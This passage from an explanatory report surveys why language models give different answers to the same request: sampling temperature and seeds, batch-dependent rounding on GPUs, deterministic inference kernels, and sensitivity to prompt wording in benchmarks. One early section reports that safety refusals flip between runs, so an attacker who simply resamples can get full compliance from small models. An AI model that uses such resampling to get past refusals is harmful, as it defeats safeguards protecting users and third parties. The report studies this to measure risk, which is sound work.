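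Some of these flips are only between a refusal and partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. This suggests that its responses vary mainly where the boundary of acceptable help is unclear.

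Flips became more common as the temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests received different labels across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. Larsen also compared single runs of this model with the majority verdict of the five seeds. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. Each single run was one of the five, so a new run would agree with the majority slightly less often.

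More flips did not mean more harm, because the models fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone. But with sampling, an attacker can ask again and may get a different response. In 13% of model-request pairs, the model complied at least once in 20 runs. For those pairs, an attacker would need a median of two attempts. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen warns that larger ones may behave differently.

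*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, running each prompt up to 100 times. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all small or old by late 2026. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt at the same temperature, 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's failed. Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs hide real differences in risk.

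The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Extra runs make the failure rate more precise and reveal more prompts that fail at least once, but they should not change the average much. Under Broadwater's marking scheme, the labels from the 100 runs would give Gemma a score of about 0.88. This is below 0.978 by about six times the standard error of the smaller test, so the two tests probably differed in something besides the number of runs, such as the marking. The definition of failure also matters, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. Only 1.3% of its responses were harmful, compared with 5.4% of Gemma's.

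Runs made close together can also give a misleading estimate of a model's variation. The engineering study also gave models 30 problems with a flaw that made them impossible to solve. Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in another run about a day later. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model between the runs or whether its normal variation was larger than the first three runs had suggested.

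### What a fixed seed does

If the airline's assistant samples with a fixed seed and writes "refused", it will write "refused" every time it receives the identical request, as long as nothing else changes. This helps engineers reproduce faults. But changing a name or date in the request slightly changes the probabilities, so the same random draws can pick different tokens.

A fixed seed can also make a test misleading. Model B, which solves every task 80% of the time, would solve about 80% of the tasks with one seed, and the same ones on every run. Its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 1, although a new request would still have a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer. Testers therefore have to vary the seed to measure run variance. Picking the best of ten seeds would not make the model more accurate on new tasks, because a seed that did well by chance on one set has no advantage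 on the next.

### What a lower temperature does

Larsen's results show that lowering the temperature can make decisions steadier. Whether it also makes them better depends on whether the most likely tokens lead to good decisions. Greedy decoding gives the answer that would be most common over many runs at temperature 1 if the answer is a single token, but not necessarily if it is longer. Suppose a model can begin a solution in four ways. The most likely opening has a probability of 40% and always leads to failure, while the other three have 20% each and always lead to success. The model succeeds on 60% of runs at temperature 1 and on none at temperature 0.

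Experiments have found that setting the temperature to 0 can improve a model's results, worsen them or leave them almost unchanged. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested the small model Phi-4 on converting nested expressions into another form and back, and accuracy was much higher at temperature 0. It rose most for the most deeply nested expressions, probably because one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested three small or older models on simple arithmetic, and the accuracy of two of them hardly changed. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview solved far fewer programming tasks and GPT-OSS 20B failed more safety prompts.

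| Study | Model | Measure | At temperature 0 | At a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Communication Bottleneck* | Phi-4 | Correct answers | 35.7% | 13.9% (at 1) |
| Grover | Mixtral-8x7B | Correct answers | 30.4% | 30.3% (at 1) |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | Devstral-2 | Tasks solved | 63.8% | 63.5% (at 0.2) |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | DeepSWE-preview | Tasks solved | 20.4% | 31.4% (at 1) |
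| Broadwater | GPT-OSS 20B | Safety failures | about 8% | about 3% (at 0.8) |

Grover describes greedy decoding as perfectly consistent, but ran it only once per question and assumed that further runs would give the same answer. Even if that assumption holds, Mixtral would repeat a wrong answer to about 70% of the questions. Temperature 0 may not even make agents consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the same coding model ran twice at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 web development tasks passed in one run but failed in the other.

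Many newer models, including the recent Claude models, do not let users choose the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, and another 25 that do not accept a seed. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. But *3DCodeBench* (2026), which had models write code for 3D objects, found that the results of Gemini 3 Flash and Pro were indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting and that later generations will reject requests that include it.

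Variation from random sampling can matter to customers who need the same input to give the same result. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which allows temperature 0, gave 65% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, whose minimum temperature is 1, did so for 13%, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The models differ in many other ways, so temperature may not be the main cause, and a customer cannot lower it on GPT-5 to find out. The remaining options are to combine several runs, for example by a vote, or have a person check the grades.

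## Variation from hardware and server load

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, because the model's probabilities can differ slightly from run to run. Computers round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other people are using it.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

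Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right. The first step gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If the computer adds in pairs instead, 1,000 + 4 again becomes 1,000, but 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The exact total is 1,012.

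Models usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. To save time, a server processes requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates how the size of the batch changes the order of addition. If four requests share a GPU with two cores, each core can work through complete sums from left to right. With only one request, one core would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum between both cores and then combines the two halves. In the three-digit example, the same request would get 1,000 on the busy server and 1,010 on the quiet one.

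The batch can change with every token as new requests arrive and finished ones leave. Users cannot see or control this. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a request's results often changed with the number of other requests in the batch, but never with their text.

Most of these tiny changes don't affect the answer, because the most likely token is usually well ahead. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered the same question on two setups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. On the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word on each setup, and the texts diverged from there.

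*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, contains the best-known demonstration. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so most of the variety came from later near-ties between tokens.

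Both birthplaces are correct, and most changes of this kind are harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often these changes affect the result. They gave two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark at temperature 0 and changed only the server load, from 8 requests at a time to 64 and then to all of them at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
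|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Mean accuracy at the three loads | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

As with paraphrased questions, individual answers changed but mean accuracy hardly did. GSM8K is easy for these models, and its solutions are short. Near-ties are more likely to occur in longer answers.

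### Why the GPU itself is not usually to blame

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for this variation, which it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, misses the main cause. According to this hypothesis, GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the GPU adds their results in a different order on each run. But when a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result is identical to the last bit, even though the calculation uses floating-point numbers and many cores.

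The finishing order matters only for an operation called an atomic add, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Kernels that generate text rarely need this operation. There is usually enough work for each core to complete whole sums alone, and when several cores share a sum, the kernel can combine their results in a fixed order with little slowdown. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore give the same answers. But each user sends only one of those requests and the others change constantly, so the same request can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab adds that servers without GPUs also have this problem.

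Cankaya's experiments largely support this account. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were all fixed, except in some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced the differences in those models to a kernel that did use atomic adds.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports another exception. On Nvidia's GH200 chip, repeating a calculation gave the same result at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced this to one kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library, and the results became identical when they turned it off. Repeatable kernels are common but not universal, so engineers have to test for them.

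Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, so other users' traffic can no longer affect the result. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

### Numerical precision

Another way to reduce the variation is to keep more digits, so that rounding errors are too small to change which of two tokens ranks higher. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about the same precision as the three-digit example. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 16 more binary digits, which makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller. For example, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 gives either 1 or about 1.008, depending on the order of addition, while in FP32 both orders give the same result.

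Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on MATH500 and the AIME'24 competition problems.

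| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

People most often quote the standard deviation of 9 points, but it comes from one model on AIME, a test with only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.33 points, so 9 points is between two and three questions. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point.

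Still, 9 points is a lot for a setting that many people consider deterministic. If a model solves half of 30 questions and its success rates follow the curve that Wang fitted, random sampling gives a single run's score a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Twelve setups give only a rough estimate, but rounding at temperature 0 seems to have moved this model's score about as much as random sampling would have.

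Reasoning models are more affected by this variation because they write more. Atil and colleagues found in *LLM Stability* (2024) that models were less consistent when their answers were longer. In the BF16 tests by Yuan and colleagues, the length of the 7B reasoning model's answer to the same AIME question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In research that claims to shorten models' reasoning, a change of GPU could therefore be mistaken for an improvement.

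Yuan and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that rounding makes scores less reliable when models sample at a temperature above 0. They averaged 16 runs of AIME'24 on each of six setups. Across the setups, the 7B reasoning model's average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so FP32 was less stable. They attribute the reversal to the small number of questions. But sampling alone would produce variation of about this size, since averaging 16 runs reduces a single-run standard deviation of 6.5 points to 1.6, and averaging 64 runs reduces it to 0.8. Testers who already average many sampled runs may therefore gain little from FP32 on a test this small.

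FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable, with at most 3.4% of answers differing between setups. It doesn't reduce the cost of arithmetic, because every calculation still runs in FP32.

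### How the two accounts fit together

Yuan and colleagues seem to disagree with Thinking Machines Lab about the cause of the variation, but their results fit the lab's explanation. They write that the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order of addition, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their paper as an example of the concurrency hypothesis. Their experiment does not depend on that hypothesis, because they changed the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, all of which can change the order of addition without any random timing.

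Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition the same, which makes answers identical under any load, but only on one setup. FP32 lets the order vary but makes its effects so small that they rarely change a token. It doesn't guarantee identical answers, but it also helps when the hardware changes.

When a model is too large for a single GPU, several GPUs can share each calculation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that the model's answers can change with the number of GPUs, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. It proposes kernels that add numbers in one fixed order both within each GPU and between GPUs. With these kernels, a model gives identical results whether it runs on one GPU or several.

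### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adjust how they split sums to suit the server's load. Always splitting them adds unnecessary work when the server is busy, while never splitting them leaves cores idle when it is quiet. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the smaller model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 short answers on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

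LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers. Later studies measured the overhead of such modes on different models and workloads.

| Study | What it compared with normal serving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers | 62% longer |
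| LMSYS | Time for 256 requests in SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% longer on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | Requests or tokens handled per second with batch-invariant kernels | Up to 74% lower |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per token in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long |

The slowdowns in the last row are so large partly because some tests overloaded the server. When a slower program cannot keep up with incoming requests, the queue grows and each request waits longer.

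In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, although few requests need deterministic output. In their example, a server running SGLang produced 931 tokens per second while handling 11 requests at once. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56% to about 415 tokens per second. This is an extreme case with a small batch, and on eight larger workloads the deterministic mode reduced output by 24% to 36%.

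Their alternative, LLM-42, relies on the fact that rounding seldom changes a token. It works in three steps:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with the usual fast kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. It then recalculates those tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. This is cheap because it can check many tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate them one after another.
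3. If all the tokens match, the server sends them to the user. If one differs, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, replaces the mismatched one with the recalculated token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

LLM-42 checks only requests marked as deterministic. In the example with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, which is close to normal speed. Even when every request had to be deterministic, the server discarded and recalculated at most 11% of the tokens.

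Newer systems have further reduced the slowdown from determinism, so the early figures no longer show how large it has to be. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. It handled 15% to 324% more traffic than batch-invariant kernels did. Detent builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation arises when the server switches between kernels as the load changes. It therefore fixes the choice of kernel in advance. When tuned for the expected traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, but settings tuned for a different kind of traffic made responses about four times slower in the worst case.

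Xin and colleagues also tested LLM-42 on a newer version of SGLang. With only 2% of requests marked as deterministic, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than that of Detent, which made every request deterministic. They developed Detent, so the comparison isn't neutral, but they checked that their version of LLM-42 ran about as fast as the original. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as negligible while the model generates its answers.

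### What users can get today

Anyone who runs an open-weight (downloadable) model can switch on a deterministic mode. vLLM's version is still in beta, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It works on recent chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the page lists several dozen models that the developers have tested with it. SGLang's version is off by default, according to *Deterministic Inference* in its documentation. It also covers sampling above temperature 0, where the same request with the same seed gets the same answer.

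Serving modes described as deterministic don't always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition of determinism. On a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and sampling state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible token at every position that both runs reach. The researchers tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of stored results from earlier requests. They also compared the scores the model produced while writing an answer with those it produced when reading the same text back.

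Three of the four configurations passed every comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma3-4B. In one vLLM configuration, changing the batch altered the scores in 103 of 296 comparisons. Qin and colleagues do not call these failures bugs, because Gemma3-4B is not on vLLM's list of checked models and a tiny difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged. The failures still show that a customer has to test the exact model and setup instead of relying on the name of a mode. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

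Customers of commercial services cannot turn on batch invariance, because the provider controls the hardware, the kernels and the load. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft guarantees identical answers. An airline that needs exactly repeatable answers would have to run an open-weight model on servers it controls or negotiate a guarantee with a provider.

### What determinism is good for

With determinism, engineers can reproduce a fault regardless of server load, then change one thing at a time to find its cause. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

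Eliminating rounding differences can also make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another calculates how to adjust the model, and rounding can make them compute different probabilities for the same token. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe that is known to fail for this reason. The reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with normal serving, but rose to 0.84 when both programs used identical calculations. They ran each version only once, on a small model.

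Audits benefit as well, because an auditor who has the same model and a record of the setup can recalculate an answer and check whether a company produced it with the model it claims to use. Cankaya shows that this may not require batch-invariant kernels. If the kernels avoid atomic adds, it is enough to record the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size at each step. The auditor could check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1% of a company's records were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one.

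A deterministic setup is less useful for benchmarks. It lets other researchers reproduce a score exactly, but that score may not be representative. On any one of the 12 setups, the 7B reasoning model would get the same AIME'24 score every time, and a reader would not learn that other setups gave quite different scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that testers who can run a benchmark many times use random sampling, average the results and report the margin of error. For those who can run it only once at temperature 0, they recommend FP32.

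Determinism doesn't make answers more accurate. Qin and colleagues point out that a program giving every token a score of zero would be deterministic but useless. In the GSM8K tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% in SGLang's deterministic mode and between 93.7% and 94.0% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Determinism also does not let anyone predict the answer to a new request, even one that only rewords an earlier one. A model running on batch-invariant kernels might refuse a passenger who asks for a "refund" but approve one who asks for their "money back", and it would repeat each answer exactly whenever it received the same request.

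## Variation from the wording of the prompt

Airline passengers ask for the same refund in different words, and the airline can't control their wording. Faghih and colleagues point out that a model's sensitivity to wording can be unfair, because language proficiency, dialect and cultural background all affect how people phrase a question. Paraphrase tests measure how often wording affects a model's answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured variation comes from the models and how much from the way the tests score their answers.

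### How a paraphrase test works

A paraphrase test gives a model the same question in several wordings and compares the results. Some testers reword the question, with synonyms or a different sentence structure. Others keep the question and change the instructions around it, the order of the answer options, or the labels of the options, for example from letters to numbers. Faghih and colleagues cite early work by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, in which trivial changes in format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that rewording the instructions could also change which model scored highest.

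Such a test is valid only if the meaning of the question stays the same. Romanou and colleagues, who built Brittlebench, accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions against this definition and found 5 failures. In one type of failure, splitting or altering the words "greater than" changed the logic of the question. Human experts checked a smaller sample, and 94% of their judgements matched GPT-5's. But a change can keep the meaning and still be unrealistic. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more typos than most people make.

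Faghih and colleagues reworded whole questions, which carries a greater risk of changing the meaning, and used a stricter procedure:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases, each with a hint such as reordering the clauses or using a polite tone.
2. Software discards paraphrases that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks that both versions ask for the same information, and a second model checks that each version implies the other.

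Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the procedure on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, but on only 92.4% of those from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics.

Even a small share of faulty paraphrases can distort the results. On GSM8K, all 13 models were on average 3 to 6 points less accurate on the paraphrases than on the original questions. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases differ in meaning from the originals, they could account for most of this loss. The researchers repeated the test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's most common result differed from its result on the original wording fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For the weaker Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to matter most for strong models on easy questions, where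 there is little real variation to measure.

Tests of short instructions can go wrong in the same way. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested models that grade other models' work. In an earlier, withdrawn version, one of the supposedly equivalent instructions reversed the meaning of yes and no, so every grader that followed both correctly looked inconsistent.

### How much accuracy changes

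Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two commercial and six open-weight models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of these models lost under the most damaging change in each group.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
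| Typos, extra spaces, missing or broken words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Ordinary paraphrases, which are closest to what the airline's passengers do, lowered the scores of most of the models by about a point or less. The exception is GPT-5, but its loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, and the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. The largest loss in the table occurred when a small model's prompt had five quotation marks at each end. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. People's own rewordings could therefore cause larger losses.

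Typos in the prompt sharply lowered accuracy on programming tasks. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on HumanEval, for example, fell from 37% to 1%. The models copied the typos into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran, so the drop had little to do with understanding. Because the spelling of a name matters in code, the typos arguably changed the task.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the effect because it includes swaps between nearly equal models. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, is a better measure. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91 for 13 of the 15 changes. It was lower for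 added quotation marks (0.67) and blank lines (0.63).

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave open-weight models the same questions with ten different prompts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question, the gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points. These figures exclude one prompt that sharply lowered every model's score. That prompt restricted the reply to a single letter, which may have kept the models from working through the question. Only some of the other prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, so part of the gap reflects differences in how the models worked through the questions, in addition to the effect of wording.

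The order of the options also mattered. The researchers moved the correct answer to the same position in every question, first always A, then always B, and so on. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 4 to 13.5 points, depending on the model. This arrangement exposes any preference for a particular letter, but the effect would be smaller on an ordinary exam, where the correct answers are spread over all the letters.

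### How often individual answers change

Faghih and colleagues report three accuracies for each model: the share of questions it gets right under every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right under at least one wording. These correspond to pass^k, mean accuracy and pass@k, with different wordings in place of repeated runs. Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding so that random sampling would not affect the results.

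| Model and benchmark | Right under all wordings | Average | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 13.1% | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% |

GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on TruthfulQA with the original wording, close to its average over all wordings. But on 27% of the questions, whether it was right depended on the wording. Each additional wording can only lower the share of questions a model gets right every time and raise the share it gets right at least once, so the gap between the two shares is comparable only between tests with similar numbers of wordings.

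The researchers interpret the last column as knowledge that the model has but cannot reliably retrieve, since a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly. This argument is convincing for the names and dates in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but weaker for TruthfulQA, where a model can sometimes be right by denying a popular myth.

They also tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, mostly because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The method seems to have made most models more willing to answer, and the gain in knowledge was small.

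*SCORE* reports a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. Switching from one wrong answer to another can lower this rate but does not change accuracy. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B had similar consistency rates across prompts on MMLU-Pro (72.0% and 70.8%), although the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate.

Some of this inconsistency would occur even if the wording stayed the same. Nalbandyan and colleagues tested models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The most consistent model gave matching answers in 69.8% of pairs when the prompt varied. The highest rate was 74.6% when only the seed varied, at a temperature of 0.7, so drawing a new sample changed the answers almost as often as changing the prompt did.

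Brittlebench's best-known result (Romanou et al.) is that the prompt accounts for about half of the variance of most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The paper's derivation separates task, prompt and run variance, but the measured prompt share includes run variance, so it is an upper bound. For GPT-5, which does not allow temperature 0, this bound may be far above the true share. Run variance alone makes up half of the total on the curve Wang fitted to other models, so a prompt share of a quarter or more could be largely sampling noise.

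Romanou and colleagues also acknowledge that harsher changes to the prompts would automatically raise the prompt share, so the figures can be used to compare models within Brittlebench but are not fixed properties of those models. A tester who used only the paraphrases would probably get a much smaller share than one who also included the typos and quotation marks.

### How much comes from the scoring

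Rewording a prompt can also change the form of the answer. If the scoring program cannot read the new form, it marks a correct answer as wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found an extreme case while testing open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Most prompts led the models to begin with a letter such as "B", but one asked them to reason first, so they began with words such as "Let" or "The".

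On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, five models averaged 80% accuracy with the other prompts and 14% with this one. With this prompt, all five scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers then rescored the same replies with a program that searched for phrases such as "Final answer", which recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. The models had mostly answered correctly, but the original scoring program had not found their answers.

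Karmakar and Chatterjee left this prompt out when they measured how far accuracy varied between prompts, but the same problem may affect their other results. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy varied by 3 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and by 92 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. A 92-point gap means the worst prompt scored below 9%. Guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably failed to read most of the replies. The researchers conclude that a model's size does not predict its robustness to prompts, but unreadable answers could obscure any such relationship.

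In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring problems explain much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. For multiple-choice questions, they first used log-likelihood scoring, a common method in which software selects the option the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. If the model would normally start with "The answer is", all the option letters may have tiny probabilities, and their ranking can depend on details of the format.

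They then let the models write their answers and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each one with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to 0.5. Rankings also became steadier, and the table shows the average rank correlation between versions for the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Models | Fixed scoring rules | Model as grader |
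|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result for MATH supports their explanation. Its scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, so a model grader had little to correct. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking stayed unstable even when a model graded the answers.

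Scoring may also explain some of the accuracy losses that Brittlebench reports. In that paper, Qwen3-32B scored 65% on the unaltered GSM8K questions and 20% with padding around the prompt. Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for the same model on a large subset of GSM8K. The two teams used different prompts and settings, but such a large gap suggests that Brittlebench's scoring program missed many correct answers even on the unaltered questions. Scoring also mattered in Messing's analysis of MMLU, where counting cut-off replies as wrong greatly raised the share of variance due to wording.

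The objection is much weaker for individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, which they take as evidence that the wording has minimal impact. On the other 27%, some versions of the instructions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, this happened on 48% of the questions. A scoring program cannot have caused these differences, because people graded the answers.

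The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini had mixed results on 12% of the SimpleQA questions in this human check and on 18% in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. On competition mathematics, the figures were 32% and 8%. The first study therefore found more sensitivity to wording in mathematics, while the second found more in SimpleQA. Their results need not match, because the first study changed the instructions and the second changed the questions.

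Whether a scoring artifact is harmless also depends on how the model is used. A passenger understands "Yes, we can refund this" as well as "APPROVED", but if the airline's payment software accepts only "APPROVED", the longer answer is a failure. Strict scoring measures what a customer like the airline needs, provided the prompt clearly states the required format.

### Whether model graders are steady enough

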